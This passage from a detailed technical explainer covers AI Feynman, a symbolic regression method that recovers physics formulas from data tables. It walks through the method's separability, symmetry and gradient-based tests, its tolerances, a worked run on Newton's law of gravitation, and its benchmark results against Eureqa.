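The Feynman equations have at most nine inputs, so this growth matters little for them. Each test only requires running the trained network on the table a few times, without retraining it. With 20 inputs, testing every division would take a lot of computation.

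The pseudocode tests single inputs first, then larger groups, and stops at the first split that passes. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, no single input separates from the other three, but the pair x₁ and x₂ separates from x₃ and x₄. The program then treats each half as a new problem and can separate its two factors.

### Solving the two parts and putting them together

After a successful product test, the program makes a table for the first part, f(x₁, c₂), using the network. For x₁x₂² with c₂ = 3, this is a table of 9x₁. The program runs the whole procedure on this table. If it succeeds, it makes the second table by dividing the original output by the formula it has just found, and multiplying by any constant factor in that formula:

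x₁x₂² / (9x₁) × 9 = x₂²

The program then solves this table, multiplies the two formulas and divides by 9, because 9x₁ · x₂² is nine times too large. For sums, it uses addition and subtraction instead of multiplication and division. If f = x₁ + x₂², the first part is x₁ + 9 and the second is x₂², so the program adds them and subtracts 9 to recover f.

The program uses the network to generate data only for the first part, which it solves using the looser error limit for network-generated tables. It then divides the original data by the formula it found to get a table for the second part. If that formula is correct, it is exact, so the second table doesn't contain the network's error. Computing the second part from the network as f(c₁, x₂)/f(c₁, c₂) would also give the right form, but the values would be approximate.

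This looser limit also lets wrong formulas pass more easily. If the first formula is slightly wrong, dividing by it distorts the second table, which may then not match any simple formula.

### Earlier tests for separability

Luo, Chen and Jiang, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used separability in symbolic regression in 2017, two years before the first AI Feynman preprint. Their paper, *A divide and conquer method for symbolic regression*, describes a test based on correlation. To test whether x₁ separates from x₂, they evaluate the function for many values of x₁ with x₂ held at A, then again with x₂ held at B. If the function is separable, the two lists of outputs lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. For x₁x₂² with x₂ fixed at 1 and then 2, the outputs are x₁ and 4x₁. For x₁ + x₂², they are x₁ + 1 and x₁ + 4. The correlation is 1 in both cases.

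One such check is not enough, because x₁x₂ + x₂² passes it without being separable. For any fixed x₂, the function is linear in x₁. Luo and colleagues therefore repeat the check with the variables' roles reversed. With x₁ fixed at 1 and then 2, the outputs are x₂ + x₂² and 2x₂ + x₂², which do not lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, so the function fails. Luo and colleagues call the method the bi-correlation test because it requires both correlations.

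The bi-correlation test covers sums, products, and products with an added constant. If both correlations are perfect for all choices of the fixed values, the function must have the form a + bu + cv + duv, where u depends only on the first group of inputs and v only on the second. If d is zero, the function is a sum. Otherwise, it equals d(u + c/d)(v + b/d) plus a constant.

One of their examples is a formula for the heat flux at the front of a sphere in a fast gas flow:

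q = 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ v³ √(ρ/R) (1 − h_w/h_s)

Here v, ρ and R each separate from the other inputs, while h_w and h_s separate only as a pair. Luo and colleagues then find each part with genetic programming, holding the inputs of the other parts fixed. AI Feynman's ratio test could simplify this example further by replacing h_w and h_s with the single input h_w/h_s.

The method of Luo and colleagues was limited to functions whose parts are all added or all multiplied. Chen, Luo and Jiang (2017), in *Block building programming for symbolic regression*, extended it to mixtures. They first divide the function into blocks that add up, and then divide each block into factors. Their example is the lift coefficient of an aeroplane, which is the sum of a contribution from the body and wings and one from the tail:

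C_L = C₁(α − α₀) + C₂ δ S₁/S₂

The first block has the factors C₁ and α − α₀, and the second has four factors, each with one input. AI Feynman can reach the same structure by repeating its tests on each new table. The same researchers soon refined the division into blocks in *A multilevel block building algorithm for fast modeling generalized separable systems* (2017).

Earlier programs also divided symbolic regression problems by testing for separability, but they had to evaluate the target function wherever the test required. This is possible when the function is a computer simulation or a repeatable experiment, but not when the only data available is a finished table. AI Feynman made such tests possible on a fixed table by evaluating a surrogate neural network in place of the function.

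### Setting two inputs equal

Some formulas have neither of these properties but become simpler when two inputs are equal. An example is the normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

f(θ, σ) = e^(−θ²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

The exponential contains both inputs, and so does the whole formula, but not in a way that any of the tests above can separate. The program uses the network to make a new table in which θ equals σ. The exponent is then −½ in every row, and the formula reduces to

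f(σ, σ) = e^(−1/2) / √(2πσ²) ≈ 0.242/σ

Setting θ = σ in the Gaussian e^(−θ²/(2σ²))/√(2πσ²) gives e^(−1/2)/√(2πσ²), which has only one input and is easy to find. Dividing the original output by this expression removes the square root and leaves e^(1/2 − θ²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm gives ½ − θ²/(2σ²), which the brute-force search can find. For example, at θ = 2 and σ = 1, the original output is 0.0540 and the one-input expression is 0.242. Their ratio is 0.223, whose logarithm is −1.5, matching ½ − 2²/2.

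AI Feynman took about 50 minutes to recover the formula for a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It took about 80 minutes on a version with mean θ₁, in which θ − θ₁ replaces θ. There, the program first found that the formula depends on θ and θ₁ only through their difference, and then set this difference equal to σ. Eureqa did not solve either problem.

The program can always set two inputs equal, so doing this, unlike passing a symmetry or separability test, does not prove anything about the original function. Dividing by the resulting simpler formula helps only if it removes something complicated. The choice of input in that formula also matters. Dividing by 0.242/θ instead of 0.242/σ would give (θ/σ)e^(1/2 − θ²/(2σ²)), whose logarithm has an extra term.

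The problem is hard partly because the database treats θ and σ as dimensionless. If both were lengths, the output would be a probability per unit length. Dimensional analysis would then multiply the output by σ and replace the inputs with θ/σ, leaving the standard normal distribution, which brute-force search can find on its own.

### How much error to allow

The network fits the function with a small error, so the tests need a tolerance even when a symmetry is exact. Udrescu and Tegmark allow a difference of up to 7 times the validation error for symmetry and 10 times for separability. With a validation error of 10⁻⁴, the limits are 0.07% and 0.1% of the output's typical size.

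The network's typical error, ε, roughly explains the size of the limits. The symmetry test compares two network values, each with its own error. If these errors are independent, the difference between them is typically √2 ε, or about 1.4ε. If they always had the same size and opposite signs, it would be 2ε.

The separability tests use four network values. In the sum test, each error counts once, so four independent errors give √4 ε = 2ε, and the worst case is 4ε. In the product test, the errors can grow or shrink. For x₁x₂² at the point (2, 4), the prediction is f(2, 3) · f(3, 4) / f(3, 3) = 18 × 48 / 27, and small errors change it as follows:

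| Value | Effect of an error of ε |
|---|---|
| f(2, 3) = 18 | 48/27 ε ≈ 1.8ε |
| f(3, 4) = 48 | 18/27 ε ≈ 0.7ε |
| f(3, 3) = 27 | 32/27 ε ≈ 1.2ε |
| f(2, 4) = 32, which the test compares with the prediction | ε |

If the errors are independent, they combine to about 2.5ε. At the corner (5, 5), where the output is 125, they combine to 5.7ε. The root-mean-square value over the whole square from 1 to 5 is again about 2.5ε.

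By this estimate, both thresholds are four or five times larger than necessary. Udrescu and Tegmark write that even 4 would be a safe threshold for symmetry if the errors followed a normal distribution. They chose 7 because it gave roughly the best results when they tested it on the 100 Feynman equations. A network's errors are often larger near the edges of the data, where it has rows on only one side to learn from, and neighbouring points tend to have similar errors, so the errors are neither independent nor equal in size.

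A higher threshold makes the program less likely to miss a true symmetry but more likely to accept a false one. Because the thresholds are multiples of the validation error, a more accurate network reduces both risks.

### When the tests go wrong

Udrescu and Tegmark write that each removal of a variable is "virtually guaranteed to be a step in the right direction". This is true if the test results are correct, but the tests can miss a property or falsely detect one.

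The product test can miss a separable function if its output covers a very large range. The first version failed on a formula for gravitational waves for this reason. Suppose f = x₁/x₂⁵, with both inputs between 1 and 5. The output ranges from 0.0003 to 5, and its root-mean-square size is 0.54. At the centre, where both inputs are 3, it is only 0.0123. If the network has a validation error of 10⁻³, a typical error is 0.00054, or 4.3% of the value at the centre. The test divides by this value, so all its predictions would be off by about 4.3%. This is 43 times the validation error, far above the limit of 10.

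Making the network more accurate overall would not help in this example, because the threshold would fall along with the error. The network would have to become especially accurate near the centre. Udrescu and Tegmark suggest limiting the range of the inputs for the test, or working with the logarithm of the output. The logarithm is ln x₁ − 5 ln x₂, which ranges only from about −8 to 1.6. It is also a sum, so the program could use the sum test and avoid dividing by a small number. Choosing c₁ and c₂ where the output is large could also work. With c₁ = 5 and c₂ = 1, none of the three values in the prediction would add more than ε to its error, although the network may be less accurate at a corner of the input range.

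The product test also fails if the output is close to zero at the centre. For example, (x₁ − 3)x₂ is separable, but with c₁ = 3 the test divides by zero, or by the network's small error there.

The opposite mistake can happen when an input barely matters. Take f = x₁² + 0.002x₁x₂, again with inputs between 1 and 5. This is not a sum of separate parts, because x₁ and x₂ appear together in the last term. However, the sum test is off by only about 0.02% of the output's typical size. With a validation error of 10⁻⁵, the limit is 0.01% and the program correctly rejects the separation. With a validation error of 10⁻⁴, the limit is 0.1% and the program accepts it. If it then solved both parts perfectly, it would return

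x₁² + 0.006x₁ + 0.006x₂ − 0.018

This formula is accurate to about 0.02%, but it has the wrong structure and could be badly wrong outside the range of the data. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1,000, for example, it gives 5.99 instead of 0.21.

### Shifting points outside the data

The symmetry test may also reject a true symmetry because it evaluates the network outside the range of its training data. The pseudocode adds 1 to both inputs, but most inputs in the database lie between 1 and 5, so any row with an input above 4 moves out of range. With two independent inputs, this happens to about 44% of rows. The network may give wrong values for these rows even if it is very accurate within the range.

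Udrescu and Tegmark write that the network only needs to be accurate within the range of the data. This is true for the separability tests, because if the data fill a rectangle, replacing an input with its average never moves a point outside. But a symmetry test that shifts every row by 1 moves some points outside the range, where the network may be inaccurate. The program could avoid this by using only the rows that stay inside after the shift, which would still leave 56% of the table.

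After dimensional analysis, the inputs are often ratios of two original columns. If both columns lie between 1 and 5, their ratio ranges from 0.2 to 5, but 86% of the ratios are below 2. A shift of 1 rarely moves the ratio beyond 5, but often moves it from a region with many rows to one with few.

In a student project, *AI-Assisted Discovery of Physics Laws*, Asoori Sriram, Bakshi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt parts of AI Feynman with a different network and first used a fixed shift of 5. This worked on data between −10 and 10, but on data between −1 and 1 it moved every point far outside the range, and the program rejected true symmetries. They then made the shift proportional to the standard deviation of the inputs, which gives about 5.8 for data between −10 and 10. They scaled the multiplication in the product and ratio tests similarly.

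The table shows how often each method reported a symmetry in eight of their test functions, all of which have at least one of the four symmetries:

| Range of the inputs | Fixed change | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 and −1 to 1 | 2 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| −10 to 10 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| −50 to 50 and −100 to 100 | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

Scaling the change solved the problem on narrow data, but on wide data the test found twice as many symmetries with the fixed change as with the scaled one. One likely reason is that a shift of 5 is small compared with a range of 100 or 200, so the output changes little whether or not there is a symmetry. With a shift of zero, every function would pass.

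The results for x₀(x₀ − x₁ − 5), which has none of the four symmetries, support this explanation. The program reported a symmetry for the two widest ranges with the fixed change, but correctly reported none for any range with the scaled change. Asoori Sriram and colleagues acknowledge that scaling is only a partial solution. The shift must be large enough to change the output noticeably if there is no symmetry, but small enough to keep most points where the network is accurate. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.15, so AI Feynman's shift of 1 is close to what their rule would give. That shift still moves 44% of the rows outside the range of the data.

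## A full run on Newton's law of gravitation, and the first test results

Finding Newton's law of gravitation took most of AI Feynman's methods in a single run. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, at the points (x₁, y₁, z₁) and (x₂, y₂, z₂), attract each other with the force

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The table has nine input columns, including one for the gravitational constant G. The formula takes 29 symbols to write as a single string, far too many for brute-force search.

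### From nine inputs to two polynomials

The program starts with the units. It divides F by Gm₁²/x₁², which has the units of a force, and replaces the nine inputs with six ratios:

a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁, f = z₁/x₁

If Φ is the new output, the function to find is now

Φ = a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²]

This is not a polynomial, and neither is 1/Φ, because inverting Φ puts a in the denominator. The program therefore trains a network on the six-input table. Adding 1 to both c and d leaves the network's output unchanged, so the program replaces c and d with g = c − d and starts again with five inputs. It then finds the same symmetry in e and f and replaces them with h = e − f.

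Four inputs remain, and the product test shows that a separates from the other three, b, g and h. The program fixes those three at their averages and uses the network to make a table for the first factor. A polynomial fit identifies this factor as a constant times a. Dividing the original data by a leaves the second factor, 1/[(b − 1)² + g² + h²]. Its inverse is b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h², a polynomial of degree 2 with five non-zero coefficients out of a possible ten.

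The table below follows one row of data through these steps. In this row G = 2, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 3, and the bodies are at (2, 1, 2) and (4, 3, 3).

| Stage | Inputs | Function | Value in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9 | Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²] | 0.667 |
| After dimensional analysis | a, b, c, d, e, f | a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²] | 1.333 |
| After the first symmetry | a, b, g, e, f | a / [(b − 1)² + g² + (e − f)²] | 1.333 |
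| After the second symmetry | a, b, g, h | a / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²] | 1.333 |
| First factor, without its constant | a | a | 3 |
| Second factor | b, g, h | 1 / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²] | 0.444 |
| Second factor, inverted | b, g, h | b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h² | 2.25 |

Multiplying the two factors, restoring the original variables and multiplying by Gm₁²/x₁² gives Newton's law. Udrescu and Tegmark report that solving this equation took about 100 minutes, the second longest time among the 100 Feynman equations. They also list it as needing a million rows of data, though the database supplies only 100,000, and they do not explain the difference.

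The law has three translational symmetries, one for each direction in space, but the program found only two. Dividing every length by x₁ had already turned x₂ − x₁ into b − 1, which contains only one variable. If the program had looked for symmetries first and used the units afterwards, three inputs would have remained instead of four: the ratio of the masses and two ratios of distances.

The choice of ratios mattered even more. If a had been m₁/m₂ instead of m₂/m₁, the inverted output would have been

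1/Φ = a[(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²]

This is a polynomial of degree 3 in six variables, with 84 possible coefficients. The program tries polynomial fits on the inverted output before it trains a network, so it could have solved the problem without training one. Its rule for choosing ratios does not favour either choice.

### The same law without units

Udrescu and Tegmark also ran the program with dimensional analysis switched off. It still found the law, but had to use the network six times:

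| Use of the network | Result | Inputs left | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = x₂ − x₁ | 8 | Gm₁m₂ / [u² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²] |
| 2 | v = y₂ − y₁ | 7 | Gm₁m₂ / [u² + v² + (z₂ − z₁)²] |
| 3 | w = z₂ − z₁ | 6 | Gm₁m₂ / (u² + v² + w²) |
| 4 | p = Gm₁ | 5 | pm₂ / (u² + v² + w²) |
| 5 | q = pm₂ | 4 | q / (u² + v² + w²) |
| 6 | Product of two parts | 1 and 3 | q and 1/(u² + v² + w²) |

This time the program found all three translational symmetries, because division by x₁ no longer hid one of them. The product test for symmetry then combined G and the two masses into one variable, which replaced much of the simplification that the units had provided before.

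Without units, the program failed to solve seven of the 100 equations. One was the energy of a moving body, E = mc²/√(1 − v²/c²). The mass m separates, but the ratio test fails on v and c because c also appears outside the ratio v/c. The program is left to find a string of about 14 symbols. With units, it can divide E by mc² and search for the same seven-symbol string that solves the relativistic mass equation.

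### The Feynman database

To test the program, Udrescu and Tegmark built the Feynman Symbolic Regression Database, a free download of about 6.5 gigabytes. They took 100 equations from the three volumes of the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, favouring complicated ones and leaving out any with derivatives or integrals. The equations have one to nine inputs. Their constants are simple fractions, e and π, and their most advanced functions are arcsine and the hyperbolic tangent.

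Many of the equations are still very simple, such as E = ħω for the energy of a photon and V = q/C for the voltage of a capacitor. Some of the harder ones are nearly the same problem, so the 100 equations amount to fewer than 100 independent tests. For example, the formulas for relativistic mass and for the charge density of a moving object both become 1/√(1 − a²) after dimensional analysis.

Another 20 equations come from four graduate textbooks on classical mechanics, electrodynamics, gravitation and quantum field theory. Udrescu and Tegmark chose these equations because they were "both famous and complicated". They include Rutherford's formula for the scattering of charged particles and the equation for the elliptical orbits that Kepler found.

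For each equation, the database provides a data table, a table of units and the correct formula. A computer generated the 100,000 rows of each data table by drawing every input at random, usually between 1 and 5, and calculating the output without noise. The range differs for some equations, to avoid dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative number. Physical constants also vary from row to row, so G is as much a variable as the masses are. (Other researchers later found faults in the database.)

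An answer f′ counts as correct if a computer algebra program, such as Mathematica or SymPy, simplifies f′ − f to exactly 0, where f is the true formula. Any rearrangement of f that the program can recognize is therefore correct. For the relativistic sum of two velocities, both (v + u)/(1 + uv/c²) and (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²) count. Taken literally, the rule rejects a formula with 0.3989 in place of 1/√(2π), which puts programs that fit constants numerically, such as Eureqa, at a disadvantage. Udrescu and Tegmark do not say how they treated such cases.

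### Results on noiseless data

Udrescu and Tegmark allowed two hours of processor time per equation. They ran Eureqa on four processors and gave it only 300 rows of each table, reasoning that a program without a neural network gains little from more data. They let it use arithmetic, fitted constants, square roots, exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines. They added arcsine and arccosine only for the equations that needed them, which helped Eureqa slightly.

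| Test set | AI Feynman | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Feynman equations | 100% | 71% |
| The same, without dimensional analysis | 93% | not applicable |
| 20 harder equations | 90% | 15% |
| Made-up formulas | 66.7% | 48.9% |

Udrescu and Tegmark used the first 100 equations, which they describe as a training set, to improve AI Feynman and choose its settings. Its perfect score on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on new equations. They selected the 20 harder equations only after fixing the settings, so these are the only held-out test of textbook physics. AI Feynman solved 18 of them and Eureqa solved 3. The gap is large, but each equation accounts for five percentage points, and the program's developers chose the equations.

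Two of the 100 solutions also seem to have gone over the time limit, because the program reached its 18-symbol set only after two hours. One of them, the formula for the magnetization of a material, then took another 27 minutes.

The made-up formulas come from a collection that James McDermott and colleagues published in 2012 for testing genetic programming. An anonymous reviewer had suggested it. The percentages correspond to 30 and 22 formulas out of 45. These formulas have less of the structure that AI Feynman looks for. One example defeated even the second version of the program:

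α³e^(−α) cos α sin α (cos α sin²α − 1)(β − 5)

Udrescu and colleagues report that the second version separated β from α, but that the part containing α was too long for brute-force search. None of the structure tests could divide that part further, because they all need at least two inputs. AI Feynman still did better than Eureqa on this collection, but by 18 percentage points instead of 75.

The published figures are not entirely consistent. Udrescu and Tegmark report that Eureqa solved 71% of the 100 equations in their abstract and results, but 68% in their conclusions. Their table of individual equations shows 71 successes. For the first version of AI Feynman, the original paper reports a score of 90% on the 20 harder equations, but Udrescu and colleagues later report 85%, one equation fewer, without explaining the change. They report 90% for the second version.

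Despite this apparent improvement, the second version probably did no better on these 20 equations. Udrescu and colleagues reran it on all 17 formulas that the first version had failed to solve, a count that matches the 2 failures among the harder 20 and the 15 among the made-up formulas. It solved four, all made-up, so both failures among the harder 20 remained.

### How much the network contributed

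For each equation, Udrescu and Tegmark list the methods that led to the solution. By this list, only seven of the 100 Feynman equations needed the network:

- the normal distribution with a variable standard deviation
- the same distribution with a variable mean as well
- Newton's law of gravitation
- the distance between two points in polar coordinates
- the electric field of a dipole
- the formula for a dielectric constant
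- the probability that a molecule changes state in an oscillating field

It is unclear how AI Feynman solved the dipole field equation, because Udrescu and Tegmark do not define the abbreviation "sm". It probably means separability by multiplication, since the solution took 47 minutes, much longer than most solutions without a network.

The other 93 equations needed only dimensional analysis, polynomial fits, brute-force search and simple transformations. (The program also solved 93 equations when run without dimensional analysis, but the matching number is a coincidence.) Eureqa failed on all seven equations that needed the network and on 22 that did not. Most of AI Feynman's lead on the 100 equations therefore came from its simpler methods. The network mattered more on the harder set, where it contributed to seven of the 18 solutions.

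AI Feynman used the units for 21 of those 22 equations. Udrescu and Tegmark do not mention giving units to Eureqa, so part of the lead may come from extra information rather than a better search. The units can't explain the whole lead, because AI Feynman still beat Eureqa 93 to 71 without them. But it relied heavily on the network in that run, and Udrescu and Tegmark did not publish a run that used neither units nor the network.

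Some of Eureqa's failures also have a common cause. Eight of the 29 equations it missed contain the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and it solved none of the equations with this factor. If Eureqa had been able to find this expression, it might have scored close to 80.

### Eureqa as a yardstick

La Cava and colleagues, who built an open benchmark called SRBench, argue that commercial programs like Eureqa are unsuitable for controlled comparisons. Users cannot control how much computation Eureqa does, how many formulas it evaluates, how much memory it uses or how it selects its final answer. Because the code is closed, nobody can trace a difference in results to a particular feature of the method. They conclude that a comparison with Eureqa shows little beyond which program did better in that test. For SRBench, they wrote an open-source program based on Eureqa's published algorithms and tested that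 instead.

La Cava and colleagues also point out that Udrescu and Tegmark compared their program only with Eureqa and reported only solution rates. A solution rate doesn't distinguish a nearly correct formula from a useless one. From their reading of the research since 2009, La Cava and colleagues expect that several other methods would beat Eureqa in a controlled test.

These objections do not affect AI Feynman's own score, since it found 18 of the 20 held-out formulas whatever the competition could do.

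### The two failures

One of the two equations that AI Feynman failed to solve gives the power that two orbiting bodies lose through gravitational waves:

P = −(32/5) (G⁴/c⁵) (m₁m₂)²(m₁ + m₂)/r⁵

Dimensional analysis reduces its five inputs to two, a = m₂/m₁ and b = rc²/(Gm₁), and leaves

−32a²(1 + a)/(5b⁵)

The program can solve for the constant factor −32/5 separately, but the rest is the 16-symbol string `aaa>**bbbbb****/`. Udrescu and Tegmark estimate that brute-force search would take about two years to reach it.

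The function is the product of a function of a and a function of b, so the program should have split it. The product test missed this because the output varies so widely. A narrower range of inputs or a logarithm might fix that. Once split, the problem would have been easy. The first part, a²(1 + a), is a polynomial of degree 3. The second becomes b⁵ when inverted, which is just beyond the polynomial fit's limit of degree 4 but can be written as a string of only nine symbols.

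The other failure is equation 2.11 in John David Jackson's *Classical Electrodynamics*, for the force on a charge q near a conducting sphere at a fixed voltage V:

F = q/(4πεy²) · [4πεVd − qdy³/(y² − d²)²]

Here d is the radius of the sphere, y is the distance of the charge from its centre and ε is the permittivity, a constant that sets the strength of electric forces. With a = d/y and b = εVy/q, dimensional analysis leaves

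a − a/[4πb(1 − a²)²]

Separability tests can't help with this formula. The variable a appears in both terms and b in only one, so the function can't be split into a sum or product that separates a from b. The program has to find the whole expression as one string of 24 symbols, which Udrescu and Tegmark estimate would take about 100 times the age of the universe.

Seven of the 24 symbols are there only to write 4π. Udrescu and Tegmark note that these seven would disappear if the data used the Coulomb constant, k = 1/(4πε), instead of ε. This alone would probably not have been enough, because the formula would still take 15 symbols, nearly as many as the gravitational-wave formula. Udrescu and Tegmark also suggest a symbol `Q` for squaring, which shortens the formula to the ten symbols `aabaQ<Q*/-`. A symbol for powers would have a similar effect.

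Udrescu and Tegmark call these "relatively minor improvements". That seems fair for the gravitational-wave formula, since the program already had a test for the structure it missed. The changes for Jackson's formula are less general. Someone who did not know the answer would have no particular reason to replace ε with k, and each extra symbol slows brute-force search on every other problem.

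## Gradient tests for more general structure

The first version of AI Feynman can merge two inputs only if they enter the formula as a sum, difference, product or ratio, so it misses combinations such as x² + y².

In the second version, Udrescu and colleagues kept the old tests and added three that use the gradient of the surrogate network. The new tests can find combinations of any form because they do not rely on a fixed list of operations.

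### Compositionality

A function is compositional if f = g(h), where h is a simpler formula that contains all the inputs. One of the Feynman equations gives the energy of a magnetic moment μ in a magnetic field with components B₁, B₂ and B₃:

E = μ√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²)

The product test separates μ. What remains is the square root of h = B₁² + B₂² + B₃².

By the chain rule, the rate of change of f with respect to each input is g′(h) times the rate of change of h:

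∇f = g′(h) ∇h

At each point, g′(h) is a single number, so the two gradients point in the same or opposite directions. At B = (1, 2, 2), the gradient of the square root is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and the gradient of h is (2, 4, 4), which points in the same direction but is six times as long.

To find h, the program computes the network's gradient in each row and scales it to length 1. It then runs a brute-force search for a formula whose gradient has the same direction as the network's in every row, ignoring the sign. The search doesn't need to find g, so the formula can be shorter than the one for f. Functions of h, such as h² or e^h, would match equally well, but the search reaches shorter formulas first. The program then replaces all the inputs with one column for h and searches for g as a function of that one input. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*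 (2024) matches gradient directions in the same way to find formulas for what individual neurons encode.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* that the test requires the gradient of h, although h is unknown. The program therefore has to start a slow search without any indication of whether there is anything to find.

### Generalized symmetry

The test for generalized symmetry avoids this problem. Suppose x and y affect the output only through one combined quantity, so that f(x, y, z) = g(h(x, y), z). The chain rule then gives

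(∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y) = g₁ · (∂h/∂x, ∂h/∂y)

where g₁ is the rate of change of g with respect to its first argument. Changing z can change g₁, which makes the gradient over x and y longer or shorter, or reverses it. It can't turn the gradient in a new direction, because h does not contain z.

| Function | Gradient over x and y | Direction when z changes | Result for the group x, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x² + y²)z | (2xz, 2yz) | Always along (x, y) | Pass |
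| (x² + y²)z + z³ | (2xz, 2yz) | Always along (x, y) | Pass |
| xz + y | (z, 1) | Along (1, 1) at z = 1 and (3, 1) at z = 3 | Fail |

The last function has a different symmetry. Its gradient with respect to x and z is (z, x), which doesn't depend on y, so the group x, z passes the test, with h = xz.

The program can run this test without knowing h, and searches for h only after a group has passed. The group can also contain more than two inputs. For example, the current in a circuit with a resistor, a coil and a capacitor is

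I = V / √[R² + (ωL − 1/(ωC))²]

After the voltage V separates, the inputs ω, L and C affect the output only through ωL − 1/(ωC). The gradient of this expression does not contain R, so these three inputs pass the test as a group.

Deng and colleagues also criticize AI Feynman for missing combinations with coefficients or powers, such as x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁x₂². The four original symmetry tests do miss these, but the generalized test can detect both because their gradient directions, (1, 2) and (x₂, 2x₁), don't depend on the other inputs. However, the program still has to search for the combination itself, and Deng and colleagues switched off brute-force search in their comparison.

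### Measuring whether the direction changes

The network's gradient is never exact, so the program needs a measure of how much the direction varies. For each row tested, it keeps the values of the inputs in the group and takes the values of the other inputs from m other rows. This gives m gradients over the group, which it scales to unit vectors v₁, …, v_m. It then computes the matrix

M = (v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_m v_mᵀ)/m

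The largest eigenvalue of M measures how well a single direction fits all the vectors. It is 1 if they all lie along one line, and smaller otherwise. The variation is one minus this eigenvalue.

Here is the calculation for the group x, y at x = 3 and y = 4, using z = 1 and z = 3:

| | (x² + y²)z | xz + y |
|---|---|---|
| Unit vector at z = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Unit vector at z = 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.949, 0.316) |
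| First row of M | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.40 |
| Second row of M | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.40, 0.30 |
| Eigenvalues | 1 and 0 | 0.947 and 0.053 |
| Variation | **0** | **0.053** |

Udrescu and colleagues describe the variation as one minus the *smallest* eigenvalue in both the paper's text and the published supplement, but their equation uses the largest. With the smallest eigenvalue, the exact symmetry in the table would get the worst possible score, 1, and the program would choose the false symmetry instead.

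The program takes the median variation over the rows, so a few rows where the network is inaccurate have little effect. It then picks the group with the smallest median. To save time, Udrescu and colleagues limited the groups to at most three inputs, which leaves 36 pairs and 84 triples for nine inputs, and 1,330 of about a million groups for 20 inputs.

The program can often build larger groups in steps. For example, it can merge x₁² + x₂² first and then add x₃² and x₄². But no pair or triple of inputs in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ passes the test, because the direction of the group's gradient always depends on the inputs left out. If this expression is part of a longer formula with a fifth input, the test can't find it.

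### Generalized additivity

The third test applies to functions of two inputs that have the form f(x, y) = F[g(x) + h(y)]. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂x is F′ · g′(x) and ∂f/∂y is F′ · h′(y). Dividing one by the other cancels F′:

s(x, y) = (∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂y) = g′(x) / h′(y)

The ratio s is therefore a function of x times a function of y, however complicated F is. The program tests whether s separates in this way.

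An example is the relativistic sum of two velocities, (x + y)/(1 + xy), with x and y as fractions of the speed of light. This function is neither a sum nor a product of separate parts. Its partial derivatives are

∂f/∂x = (1 − y²)/(1 + xy)² and ∂f/∂y = (1 − x²)/(1 + xy)²

and their ratio is

s = (1 − y²)/(1 − x²)

This is separable, with g′(x) = 1/(1 − x²) and h′(y) = 1/(1 − y²). Integrating gives g(x) = artanh x and h(y) = artanh y, where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. The outer function F is the hyperbolic tangent. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, the sum is 0.549 + 0.203 = 0.752, and tanh 0.752 is 0.636, which equals 0.7/1.1.

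AI Feynman follows the same steps. It solves the two parts of s as separate problems with one input each, integrates the results symbolically, and replaces x and y with g(x) + h(y). It then looks for F. If it can't find g and h this way, it trains another network with the form F[g(x) + h(y)] built in, and looks for formulas for F, g and h.

Deng and colleagues point out that the test can't distinguish a sum inside F from a product, and they call the products false positives. For xy², for example, the ratio is y/(2x), which is separable. But when both factors are positive, a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. Here xy² = e^(ln x + 2 ln y), so the function does have the form F[g(x) + h(y)]. This form takes longer to solve, because the program has to find two logarithms and an exponential, where the ordinary product test would have given x and y² directly.

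To test the ratio numerically, the program takes its logarithm, u = ln s, which turns a product into a sum. If u is a sum of a function of x and a function of y, its mixed derivative u_xy is zero. (Subscripts here mean derivatives, so u_xy is the rate at which the x-derivative of u changes with y.) The score is

S = u_xy² / (|u_xx u_yy| + u_xy²)

The score S ranges from 0 to 1, and a function passes if its median score over the data is below 0.1, a threshold that Udrescu and colleagues chose by experiment. For the sum of two velocities, u_xy is zero and so is S. For x² + xy, the ratio is (2x + y)/x, and S is 4/(2 + y/x)². If x and y come from the same range, the median of y/x is 1 and the median score is 0.44, so the function fails.

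The score doesn't work for some very simple functions. If f depends only on x + y, then s is 1 everywhere and all the derivatives of u are zero, so with a real network S is one small error divided by another. The older test for sums covers this case.

### Why the network must be smooth and accurate

The ratio s contains first derivatives of the network, and S contains second derivatives of ln s, so the test uses third derivatives of the network. Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second and third derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and S becomes zero divided by zero. The second version instead uses the hyperbolic tangent, which is smooth, in a network with four hidden layers, two with 128 neurons and two with 64.

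Even a smooth network can have poor derivatives. Suppose a network is accurate to 10⁻⁴, but its error is a small ripple, 10⁻⁴ sin(20x). Each derivative multiplies the size of the ripple by 20:

| Quantity | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Network output | 0.0001 |
| First derivative | 0.002 |
| Second derivative | 0.04 |
| Third derivative | 0.8 |

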